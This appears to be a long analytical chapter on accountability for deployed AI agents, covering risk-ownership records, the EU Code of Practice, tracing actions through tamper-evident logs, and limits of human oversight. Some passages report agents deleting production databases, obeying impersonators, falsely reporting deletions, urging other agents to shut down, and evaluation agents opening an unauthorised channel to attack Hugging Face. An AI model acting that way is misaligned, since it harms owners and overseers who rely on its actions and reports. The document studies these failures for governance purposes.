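| Outcome | The agent destroys the production database and every backup it can reach |
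| Worst credible loss | $5 million |
| Estimated chance | One in 10 million per task, or about 6% over six months |
| Evidence | Engineers' estimate; a clean pilot of 20,000 tasks rules out only rates above 1 in 6,667 |
| Safeguards | Backups with a second provider, human approval of deletions, review of every transcript that includes one; $100,000 a month |
| Risk owner | Helen Marsh, head of billing, who may pause the agent, cut its permissions and spend the safeguards budget |
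| Deputy | Marsh's operations manager, with the same powers when she is away |
| Owner's limit | Marsh may accept a worst credible loss of up to $250,000 |
| Who signs for the remaining risk | Tom Reilly, chief operating officer, whose limit is $10 million |
| Independent opinion | The chief risk officer's written view, attached even if Reilly disagrees with it |
| Expiry | After six months, or sooner if the model, the permissions, Marsh or Reilly changes; the agent then can't delete anything until someone signs again |

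Marsh manages the risk but can't sign for it, because $5 million is 20 times her signing limit. The chief risk officer doesn't sign for it either. If she did, she would be approving a risk she is supposed to check, and Marsh and Reilly could treat it as hers.

The evidence entry should worry Reilly most. After paying for the safeguards, the company saves $2 per task, so the agent breaks even if the chance of a $5 million loss on each task is one in 2.5 million. The engineers estimate one in 10 million. Reilly is therefore betting that the true chance is no more than four times their estimate, and he can't check that from the pilot. He might reasonably sign, or he might refuse and ask whether a billing agent needs to delete anything.

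Reilly's signature makes him accountable within the company. Whether a court would also hold him personally liable depends on the law. The record also protects Marsh. If the database disappears in month four, the board can see that she reported a 6% chance of this and that Reilly accepted the risk, which makes it harder to dismiss her for bad luck.

### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU has a more elaborate scheme for the companies that build the most powerful models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary tool that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act binds them whether or not they sign the code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, among others, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

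That chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting wrote, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy (*Safety & Security Chapter*), that they had assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. PocketOS would not be one of them. The chapter also deals with risks to the European market or to society as a whole, and the loss of one company's reservations is not such a risk.

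Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the work of managing risk into four responsibilities. These closely resemble the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model, which banks and other large companies have used for years.

| Responsibility | What the holder does | Who holds it | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|---|
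| Oversight | Oversees how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or an independent council | Governing body |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product, who pass parts of the job to operational managers | First line |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the owners, checks their work and carries out risk assessments | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer | Second line |
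| Assurance | Tells the board whether the system is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Third line |

Signatories give ownership of the risk to the people who run research and product, because those activities create it. A head of product can delay a launch or cut a feature, while an adviser in another department can only ask for it, though this arrangement may look like a conflict of interest.

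The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product. Samwald and colleagues don't explain this rule directly, but in a later passage on risk culture they want staff who assess risk to have enough independence, and the right incentives, to do it without bias. The two managers in the last section show why that matters, because the one who skipped the safeguards reported $100,000 a month more than the other whenever nothing went wrong. An executive who both ran the product and monitored its risk would have to write an assessment that made their own results look worse.

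The rule is only one of several conditions that together create a presumption that a company has allocated responsibility properly, and a company could try to show this another way. For small and mid-sized companies, the text requires an executive who supports and monitors, but it doesn't repeat the ban. And in any company, the head of product and the chief risk officer may both report to a chief executive who wants the launch, so it matters that oversight and assurance lead to the board, which can overrule the chief executive.

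Commitment 8 also requires signatories to give the people who hold these responsibilities staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but running a task thousands of times to find a rare failure takes a lot of it, and a monitoring team that has to borrow it from the product team probably won't get it until after the launch.

### Tools for ordinary deployers

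Most companies that use agents don't train frontier models, so they have to adapt more general tools, such as the three lines model, which scales down fairly well. A company with eight employees can't afford a chief risk officer and an internal auditor, but it can have one person run the agent and another check once a month that the backups work.

A responsibility matrix, or RACI chart, lists tasks down the side and people across the top. Each cell shows whether that person is responsible for doing the task, accountable for the result, consulted beforehand or informed afterwards. The usual rule is that each task has exactly one accountable person. The chart is easy to make and read, and it quickly shows which tasks have no accountable person or more than one.

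The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is broader. It is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under govern, organisations should keep an inventory of their AI systems, document who does what, and have senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Under manage, they should assign people to switch off systems that misbehave. Because the framework is meant to apply to any AI system in any industry, it is vague, and a company could follow it carefully and still not know whether Marsh or Reilly should sign.

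IMDA's framework for agents suggests duties for four groups. Senior leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent. Security teams set baseline protections and attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users follow the rules and report problems. In one case study, the accounting firm PwC Singapore goes further and names a "use case owner" for an agent system that drafts reports. A technology risk team advises, another team builds and maintains the system, and experts check each draft, but the use case owner remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure people oversee the system properly.

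However, the framework says "organisations" should decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, without specifying who should make that decision or sign for it. The framework is also voluntary. In May, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) published its reply to Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament who had asked what would lead the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors.

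### Why the usual matrix struggles with agents

In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (July 2026), an independent researcher, argued that when an agent does something harmful on its own, the cause may lie with the model, the person who wrote the instructions, the owner of the tool it used or the manager who approved it, and "no standard RACI cleanly resolves it". Iyer thinks general frameworks such as NIST's are too high-level to help engineering managers, and that technical lists of threats cover systems but not who is responsible for them.

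Iyer tested the idea on three imaginary teams. One wrote ordinary software, one used AI to make recommendations that people approved, and one, the "AI-native" team, ran agents that acted on their own. Each team had a list of what it owned, which alarms it had and who could reverse a change. Iyer put each team through the failures that could happen to it, such as an agent gaining extra authority halfway through a task. A team could score up to two points for detecting a failure, two for containing it and two for passing it to a clear owner. A total of two or less meant the team had barely any protection.

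The ordinary team had no scores that low in 4 scenarios, the mixed team had none in 9, and the AI-native team had 5 in 15. Iyer then gave the AI-native team additional owners for the descriptions of what each tool does, the chain of actions an agent takes, and the boundary where another team relies on the agent's output. With nothing else changed, all five low scores disappeared.

This result is close to circular. Iyer assumed that AI-native teams lack those three owners, and a third of the score measures ownership. Iyer acknowledges this and shows that the main finding fails without the assumption. The finding therefore depends on whether real teams lack these owners, and the evidence for that is thin. It consists of a few public incidents and a panel of three senior engineering managers, only one of whom had a team shipping autonomous agents. The paper makes a good case that the gap can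 exist but can't show how common it is.

I think the problem with RACI charts is that their rows are tasks, and an agent can do something that nobody listed as a task. A chart for PocketOS might have made a developer accountable for fixing credentials in staging, but it wouldn't have had a row for deleting the production volume in the process. A row for "loss of the production database, from any cause" would cover the deletion, whatever the agent was trying to do.

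Iyer's approach is still useful, because the person who answers for the database may not control the tools. Marsh needs someone who can disable a faulty tool and someone else who can move the model back to an earlier version. As a baseline, Iyer recommends an owner, an alarm and a power to intervene for each of these components.

### Where ownership breaks down

Ownership often looks complete on paper. The record for the billing agent could still fail in at least four ways.

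Split ownership is the hardest ownership problem to see from inside any one team. Iyer describes a case in which one team's agent produces estimates and another team's software treats them as facts. When something goes wrong, the first team finds that its outputs were within the agreed range, and the second finds that it received an input it doesn't control. Both findings are correct, so neither team fixes the problem. Iyer's real example is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that averaged people's incomes and treated the average as what they had earned each fortnight. It raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. The comparison is imperfect because Robodebt used arithmetic rather than AI. A royal commission also found that officials had received legal advice against the method before the scheme began, so somebody knew about the problem, which is a different failure from nobody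 owning it.

An owner may also lack authority. Iyer lists a case in which an alarm goes off but no one has the power to reverse the change. A company can easily test for this by asking Marsh to pause the agent on an ordinary day and timing how long she takes. If she needs permission from the head of engineering, the head of engineering is the real owner and the record is wrong. The billing agent does about 3,300 tasks a day, so during a two-day wait for permission it would do about 6,600 more tasks, even though its owner already distrusts it. If the database is lost in that time, Marsh becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because the record names her as the owner and she is blamed for a failure she lacked the authority to stop.

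If a company has 40 ownership records and its managers change jobs every three years on average, about 13 records will lose their owner each year. An annual review will find these vacancies about six months late on average. The deputy can cover for a few weeks, but a successor should then read the record and sign it afresh, because they may think the old safeguards were inadequate. If nobody is willing to sign, the risk may be greater than the company thought.

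Committees fail differently, by putting off decisions while the agent keeps running. Suppose one postpones its decision on the original billing agent, without safeguards, at two monthly meetings. The minutes will record no decision, but the committee has in effect accepted the risk for two months, at an average cost of $400,000. The delay will probably look harmless, because there is an 82% chance that no disaster happens in those two months. With an expiry date, the agent loses its dangerous permissions if the committee doesn't decide, so the people who want those permissions restored have a reason to put the item at the top of the agenda.

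### One owner or several

The strongest reason to name one person is Thompson's problem of many hands. When five people share a risk, each can assume before a failure that another has checked the backups, and each can blame the other four afterwards. A single owner can't do either. Having one owner also makes the response quicker. Most of the PocketOS outage seems to have passed before the right person at Railway acted, and a customer whose database is missing doesn't want to work out which of several joint owners to call.

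There are also serious arguments for shared ownership. No one person is likely to understand the model, the tools, the database and the customers well enough to judge every risk. A single owner can be ill, overworked or too attached to the project. Naming one person can also let everyone else stop thinking about the risk, including the executives who set the budget and the deadline. Even the EU Code gives ownership to "suitable members" of the executive team, in the plural, and lets them delegate parts of it.

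The two positions differ less than they seem to, because people can share the work without sharing the decision. At PwC Singapore, three groups work on the report-drafting system, but one use case owner remains accountable. I think most agents should have one owner for each outcome and specialists who own the parts. This works only if the specialists are required to act when the owner asks.

Naming an owner works less well between teams that can't give each other orders. Iyer recommends that the team that produces an output and the team that uses it name a joint owner. If the company names two people, it should also name the manager above them who decides when they disagree. Separate companies, such as PocketOS and Railway, have no such manager, so they have to settle the matter in a contract.

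### Evaluators from outside

Everyone discussed so far, including the internal auditor, works for the company. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators a place within their organisations.

Evaluators had started from a weak position. METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had covered agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, but it came from a pilot that lasted a few weeks.

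On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR publishes, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest of three tiers, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

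Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners and their regulator can order it to change. Anthropic chose METR, and CNA notes that experts see this kind of choice as a threat to independence at both companies.

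OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

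thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms under which six Apollo researchers will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI selects the employees they can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

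In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that conversations with staff help them find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a fair answer for a pilot, but Von Arx is right about the value of talking to staff. Documents are unlikely to show that a risk owner lacks authority, but a junior engineer could probably tell an evaluator.

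In Bovens's terms, these evaluators can ask questions and pass judgement, but the main consequence they can impose is bad publicity. They can't pause an agent or formally accept a risk, so the company still needs internal owners who can.

Organisational independence also has limits. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) points out that two organisations could meet the technical, managerial and financial conditions for independent checking in IEEE 1012, an engineering standard, and still miss the same faults because they use the same AI model. Ghanem proposes measuring this. In an invented example, an agent makes a serious error in 1% of tasks, and a checking model misses 10% of errors that researchers took from other sources and planted. If the two fail independently, one task in 1,000 will contain an error that gets through. If the checker misses half of the agent's own errors,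 the figure is one in 200, five times as many. Ghanem treats the claim that AI builders, defenders and testers fail together as a hypothesis, but a chief risk officer who checks Claude's work with Claude should find out whether the checker misses Claude's own errors more often than planted ones, and by how much.

An ordinary deployer, which can't expect six METR researchers to work inside the company, can ask someone outside the billing team to rebuild the database from the copies the agent can't reach and report the result to Reilly as well as Marsh.

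## Tracing an agent's action back to a person

Naming Helen Marsh as a risk owner helps only if the company can tell that the billing agent caused a particular loss. The company may run dozens of agents, each taking work from several employees at once. To trace a harmful action to someone who can explain it, an investigator needs a chain of records that the company started keeping before anything went wrong.

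### A bad refund run, traced backwards

Suppose the billing agent sends $75 refunds to 4,500 customers after an outage that affected only 400 of them. The other 4,100 refunds cost the company $307,500. The investigator starts at the payment system, which issued the refunds, and works backwards through these hypothetical records.

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Payment log | Credential 881 made 4,500 refunds, starting at 14:02 |
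| Credential record | At 14:01 the access system issued credential 881 to copy 7 of the billing agent, for 15 minutes and only for refunds on task 5512 |
| Delegation record | Priya Shah, an accounts clerk, opened task 5512 and attached a list of customers |
| Permission record | Marsh allowed the agent to make refunds of up to $100 each, with no limit on the total |
| Agent directory | Daniel Cole, billing systems manager, is the agent's current sponsor |

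Shah assigned the task to the agent, and Marsh gave the agent the power to do it. Cole, the sponsor, is the employee who can explain what the agent is for and whether the company still needs it. The agent may have several risk owners, so an investigator who doesn't yet know what happened needs one person to call first. Cole is that person, even though he may have done nothing wrong.

A chain like this can also prevent harm. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that an agent doing a task for one person carry both its own identity and that person's. The agent can then do only what both are permitted to do, and the logs show both names. If Shah could refund no more than $5,000 a day, an agent working for her would have had to stop after 66 refunds.

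Like the ownership records, the directory needs updating whenever people or agents change. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes identities that remain after their agents are gone, and "identity drift", in which an agent gains capabilities while its level of authorisation stays the same. If Cole left in March and nobody replaced him, the last record gives the investigator a disconnected phone number.

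### How a shared login breaks the chain

Now suppose the company had given all its billing software one account to save effort. The payment log would show that "billing-service" made 4,500 refunds, but not which of a dozen agents and scripts was responsible. The investigator might find the right one by comparing times, but two copies of the same agent running at 14:02 would look identical. Thakker warns that companies can recreate this problem with a proxy, a program that adds passwords to agents' requests so that the agents never hold them. If the proxy uses the same password for every agent, the logs won't show which agent made a request.

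A borrowed login is worse, because it gives the investigator the wrong name. If the agent had used Shah's own account, the log would attribute the refunds to her. The speed of 4,500 refunds in 15 minutes would suggest a program, but a single large payment would offer no such clue, and Shah would have to prove that she didn't make it. The same confusion would let a dishonest clerk steal money and blame the agent.

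Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, which means that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that agents undermine it when they run under a user's local account, which many developers find convenient. It also points out that a fixed API key doesn't prove identity, since anyone who has the key can use it. A log entry for a token like the one in the PocketOS case therefore shows only that the caller had the token. Newer protocols reduce this problem by requiring the caller to prove that it also holds a separate secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself.

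### Agents that obeyed strangers

Even an agent with its own identity may fail to identify who is giving it orders. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six agents built with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Each agent had a human owner and ran on its own virtual machine, with email, access to the chat service Discord, and almost no restrictions on the commands it could run. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

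The agents carried out most requests from people who didn't own them, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. When a researcher told one agent, Ash, that he was running out of time, Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and then the text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number but handed over the whole email that contained it.

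Impersonation also worked, on the second attempt. A researcher first changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris, but Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no memory of the earlier exchange. Ash accepted him as Chris, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave him administrative access.

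Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not measure how often agents fail. The agents resisted several attacks, including repeated requests to forge an email. Both models are also now old. But one successful attack is enough to show that a delegation record can be false. If Ash had recorded who ordered the deletion, the record would presumably have named Chris. The record should therefore come from a system that checks the person's account or signature before the request reaches the agent.

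### Logs the agent cannot rewrite

The files Ash deleted included records of its interactions with people, so the impostor had also got it to destroy part of the evidence. In another test, Ash reported deleting an email that contained a secret, but its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. A company that relied on Ash's own notes would have had missing records in the first case and a false one in the second.

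The log is safer if the payment and access systems write it, on a server where the agent has no permission to change anything. A hash chain makes later tampering visible. The logging program calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one used to calculate entry 501's hash. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash, so the company regularly sends the latest one to an outside party, who will notice if it changes.

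This protects entries only after the program has written them. It can't reveal that an agent used a system with no logging, or that Shah's colleague was sitting at her desk.

### What companies can use today

Researchers have proposed most of the missing mechanisms for tracing an agent's action back to a person. Shapira and colleagues cite recommendations from 2023 for identifiers that link an agent to a human and for logs of the agent's actions and reasoning. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, covers delegation by extending the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. One digital token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third records that the user has authorised the agent to act within certain limits. A website that receives all three can check the agent's authority before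 allowing it to act.

Some commercial directories now link agents to people. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, requires a human sponsor for the agent identities it creates. But a directory can list only agents that somebody has registered, and a coding agent running on a developer's laptop under the developer's login may never appear in it.

NIST began work on the whole chain in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how companies should connect an agent's identity to a person's, and how they could keep tamper-proof logs of what agents do and intend. NIST received more than 600 responses and published ten principles in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these include making each agent traceable to whoever launched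 it and recording its actions in a log it cannot alter. Knowing who launched an agent isn't always enough. The engineer who launched the billing agent had never seen Shah's list.

NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet all ten principles, and it has not yet published its practical guide. Companies can already give agents separate identities and short-lived credentials. It is harder to preserve the chain linking an agent's action to a person when a task passes through several organisations' systems.

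### When one agent sets off another

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The request was harmless, and the user never knew the other agents existed. If each agent passes on the user's identity along with a narrower set of permissions, an investigator can still follow the chain back to the request. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a proposed standard intended to do this.

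A log of credentials helps only when one agent knowingly gives another a task. Agents can also influence each other without delegating anything. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time, and added a holiday on which Ash should try to make other agents shut down. Ash tried, and also shared the link with another agent without being asked. A log of credentials would show Ash acting under its own identity, with permissions from its owner. To find the researcher, an investigator would need to know which documents Ash had read and who had edited them. Booth and colleagues include records of where prompts and data came from among the things NIST might explore.

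Shapira and colleagues conclude that when agents trigger one another, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that "resist clean attribution". They leave open whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the person who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent.

How much it matters which agent acted depends on who owns the agents. Biometric Update's report on Kantara describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation during cybersecurity evaluations but set up an unauthorised communication channel. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers need to know which agent found the first working password, but Hugging Face doesn't, because the same company ran all of them. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 different customers, Hugging Face would have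 had to identify the agent before it knew whom to ask for an explanation.

### Weighing each party's contribution

Once investigators have found everyone in the chain, they still have to decide how much each person or company contributed. Mukherjee and Chang propose using the agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it, without treating the agent as a legal person. They use its goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its predictive processing (what it could anticipate) for foresight, and its safety architecture for the care that people took. Their Operational Agency Graph places these features on a map of the causal links between people, organisations and AI systems, to help a court divide culpability among developers, deployers, users and anyone who modified the model.

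As a test, suppose that Shah attached the full customer list to the refund run instead of the much shorter outage list. Before making the payments, the agent noted that most of these customers had not lost service, but it carried on. On goal-directedness, the agent was trying to finish the job Shah had given it, and nothing suggests that anyone wanted to lose money. On predictive processing, the note shows that the system had enough information to anticipate the mistake. The safety architecture was poor because it limited each refund but not the total.

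The next step is to connect these findings to the people who could have changed the outcome. One way is to ask, for each party, what would have happened if they had acted differently.

| Party | Contribution | If it had acted differently | What the investigator still needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Supplied a model that noticed the mismatch and continued | The agent might have stopped before paying | Whether tests had shown this behaviour, and whether the developer warned customers |
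| Deployer | Set no limit on total refunds | A daily limit of $50,000 would have covered the $30,000 of correct refunds and kept the loss below $50,000 | Whether anyone had asked for a limit |
| User | Attached the wrong list | No wrong refunds | Whether she could easily have noticed |

Changing any one of these contributions might have prevented most or all of the loss, so the graph alone doesn't determine how to divide the $307,500. Somebody has to judge how careful each party should have been. The company probably deserves the largest share, because it could easily have set a limit and should have expected a clerk to attach the wrong file eventually. The developer's share depends heavily on what its tests had shown.

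Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would weigh the same links differently. His Downstream Principle makes whoever receives something responsible for deciding whether to accept it. The company chose to act on the model's output, so it can't easily blame the developer. Burgess gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent and the end user final responsibility for using the service at all. This view is useful against deployers who blame their suppliers, but it puts too much responsibility on Shah, who could not inspect the model or change the refund limit. Burgess also accepts that in complex systems it may be impossible to trace a decision to any particular person.

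Even a perfect log would leave the last column of the table mostly blank. It would show that Shah attached the wrong list, but not that the two files had almost the same name or that she had been on the job for three days. It would include Marsh's approval, but not Cole's email warning her about the missing limit. The log establishes who delegated what, but to judge who should have known better, an investigator also needs training records, near-miss reports and interviews.

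The agent's note, written before the payments, is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, but it is still limited because a model can act on information it never writes down. Also, if such notes count as evidence of foresight, a company that keeps no transcripts will look less able to foresee harm than one that keeps them all, so investigators should count a missing log against whoever was supposed to keep it.

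### How much to keep, and for how long

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. An ordinary billing or coding agent usually wouldn't count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't generally require the log to name the person who gave the agent its task. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified the results.

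Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. The fourth Anthropic incident happened in January, and staff found it in August. A company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence before it discovered the incident.

Storing every record is cheap. If each of the billing agent's 100,000 monthly tasks produced 5 megabytes of records, a year's worth would come to 6,000 gigabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, the company would pay $120 a month to store it, compared with the $200,000 the agent saves in a normal month after safeguards. Setting up separate identities, protecting the logs and searching them would cost much more, mainly in staff time. A small company could reasonably start with the agents that can move money or delete data.

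Privacy is a more serious objection. A full transcript may contain customers' bank details, medical information and private messages, so a complete archive is an attractive target for thieves. NIST notes that companies often leave passwords and tokens unprotected in logs, where another agent could find and use them. The company can remove passwords before storing anything, and keep the chain of names, credentials and actions separately from the full transcript. It can keep the chain for years because the chain is less sensitive, and it can encrypt the transcript, require two people to open it, and delete it sooner.

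Deleting the text early would mean losing the agent's note about the mismatched list. A sensible compromise is to keep full transcripts longer only for tasks that involve a payment or a deletion, which make up about 1% of the billing agent's work.

Employees also have reason to worry, because a log that connects every task to a name lets a manager count each clerk's mistakes. The company can restrict the logs to investigations and record who opens them. If clerks don't trust the company to follow that rule, some may start giving the agent work through a colleague's login, and an investigation of that work would begin with the wrong person.

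## What a human overseer can be held responsible for

An overseer is the person who approves, watches or can stop an agent while it runs. When investigators trace a bad payment or a deletion back through the logs, they will often find that an overseer approved it. That record shows only that someone clicked "approve", and whether that person deserves blame depends on what they could see, how long they had and what they could have done.

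### Approval, supervision and review

Companies oversee agents in three main ways.

| Form of oversight | What the overseer sees | Time to act | Rare failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | One proposed command or payment | Unlimited in theory, but usually seconds, because the agent is waiting | A dangerous request that looks like the hundreds of safe ones before it |
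| Live supervision with a stop control | A stream of actions as the agent takes them | Seconds or minutes | Anything that finishes before the overseer reacts |
| Review afterwards | The finished work or a transcript | Hours or days | Anything irreversible, and mistakes that look correct |

Only requiring approval first could have prevented a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS, and even that might not have saved the database. Crane says he didn't know what the token could do, so he might well have approved the command if Cursor had shown it to him without explanation.

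Live supervision suits failures whose damage builds up over time. The billing agent's bad refund run paid out about $22,500 a minute for 15 minutes, so an overseer who stopped it after three minutes would have limited the payments to about $67,500 instead of $337,500. But few people watch that closely. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes opening three or four sessions of Claude Code at once and checking on them when he needs to.

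Reviewing an agent's finished work is most effective before that work takes effect. Programmers often submit a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reads before it is added to the live program. This offers no protection if the colleague doesn't read it. An Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". A quick read may not be enough either. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code review firm, described AI-written code that looked valid and could have passed a quick review, but would have taken down the company's database.

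### Four conditions for blaming an overseer

Moral responsibility requires knowledge and control. For an overseer, knowledge means having the right information and enough time to use it. Control means having the authority to say no and a working way to intervene. If any of these four is missing, it is unfair to blame the overseer for a failure they did not prevent.

The information given to an overseer has to cover what the action will do, which system it will affect, and whether anyone can undo it. An overseer can't tell from a storage volume's name and a delete command that the backups will disappear too.

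Having time means having enough minutes for each decision and few enough decisions to take each one seriously. An overseer with authority can refuse without asking a manager or being penalized for the delay. The means to intervene must work as fast as the agent acts. A stop button that takes ten seconds to find would have been useless at PocketOS, and so would an approval setting with a bug like the one Crane says Cursor admitted to.

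An overseer who had all four and didn't look has no excuse. Someone who turned the checks off is to blame for that decision, not for missing a particular command. Nolan describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, whose Claude Code agent destroyed his website's live database after a setup mistake on a new laptop. Amazon's support staff helped him recover the data. Grigorev wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed the safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. He could have kept those checks, so his verdict on himself seems fair. The same verdict would be less fair to an employee whose manager had told everyone to turn the prompts off.

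### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes most of these conditions for high-risk systems. Article 14 sets out how providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 covers what deployers must do.

| Condition | Article 14, on design | Article 26, on use |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output | Overseers have the necessary competence and training |
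| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though overseers must have "the necessary support" |
| Authority | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | Deployers give overseers the necessary authority |
| Means to intervene | A stop button or similar procedure brings the system to a halt in a safe state | Deployers suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk |

A court could interpret Article 14's requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" to mean that overseers must have enough time, but a deployer could also give a trained, authorised overseer 300 decisions a day and claim to have complied. The Act requires two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification separately before a deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control, but it has no such rule for deleting a database.

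Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer mostly controls the context, including how many requests each overseer handles and whether overseers face complaints for being slow.

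None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed both articles to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension, because legislators fixed the dates instead of tying them to the publication of technical standards.

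The rules don't apply to systems in use before those dates unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 could stay outside the law indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*).

Even then, the overseers of ordinary coding and billing agents usually won't get these protections. The Act's training duty does apply to ordinary deployers, but the July regulation weakened it from ensuring that their staff understand AI to taking measures to support that understanding.

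### One dangerous request every 333 working days

Suppose a reviewer approves or rejects 300 requests a day, and one request in 100,000 is dangerous. On average, the reviewer will see one dangerous request every 333 working days. With 230 working days in a year, that is about one every 17 months, and the chance of a whole year without any is about 50%.

If the reviewer spent two minutes on each request, a day's requests would take ten hours. At ten seconds each, they would take 50 minutes and leave time for the rest of the job, so most people would settle closer to ten seconds. They would also learn that reading carefully never seems to matter. Someone who approved everything unread would be right 99.999% of the time, and half of such reviewers would make no mistakes in a year. In a year with no bad requests, a colleague who read every request would also catch nothing, and would seem slower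 than the others.

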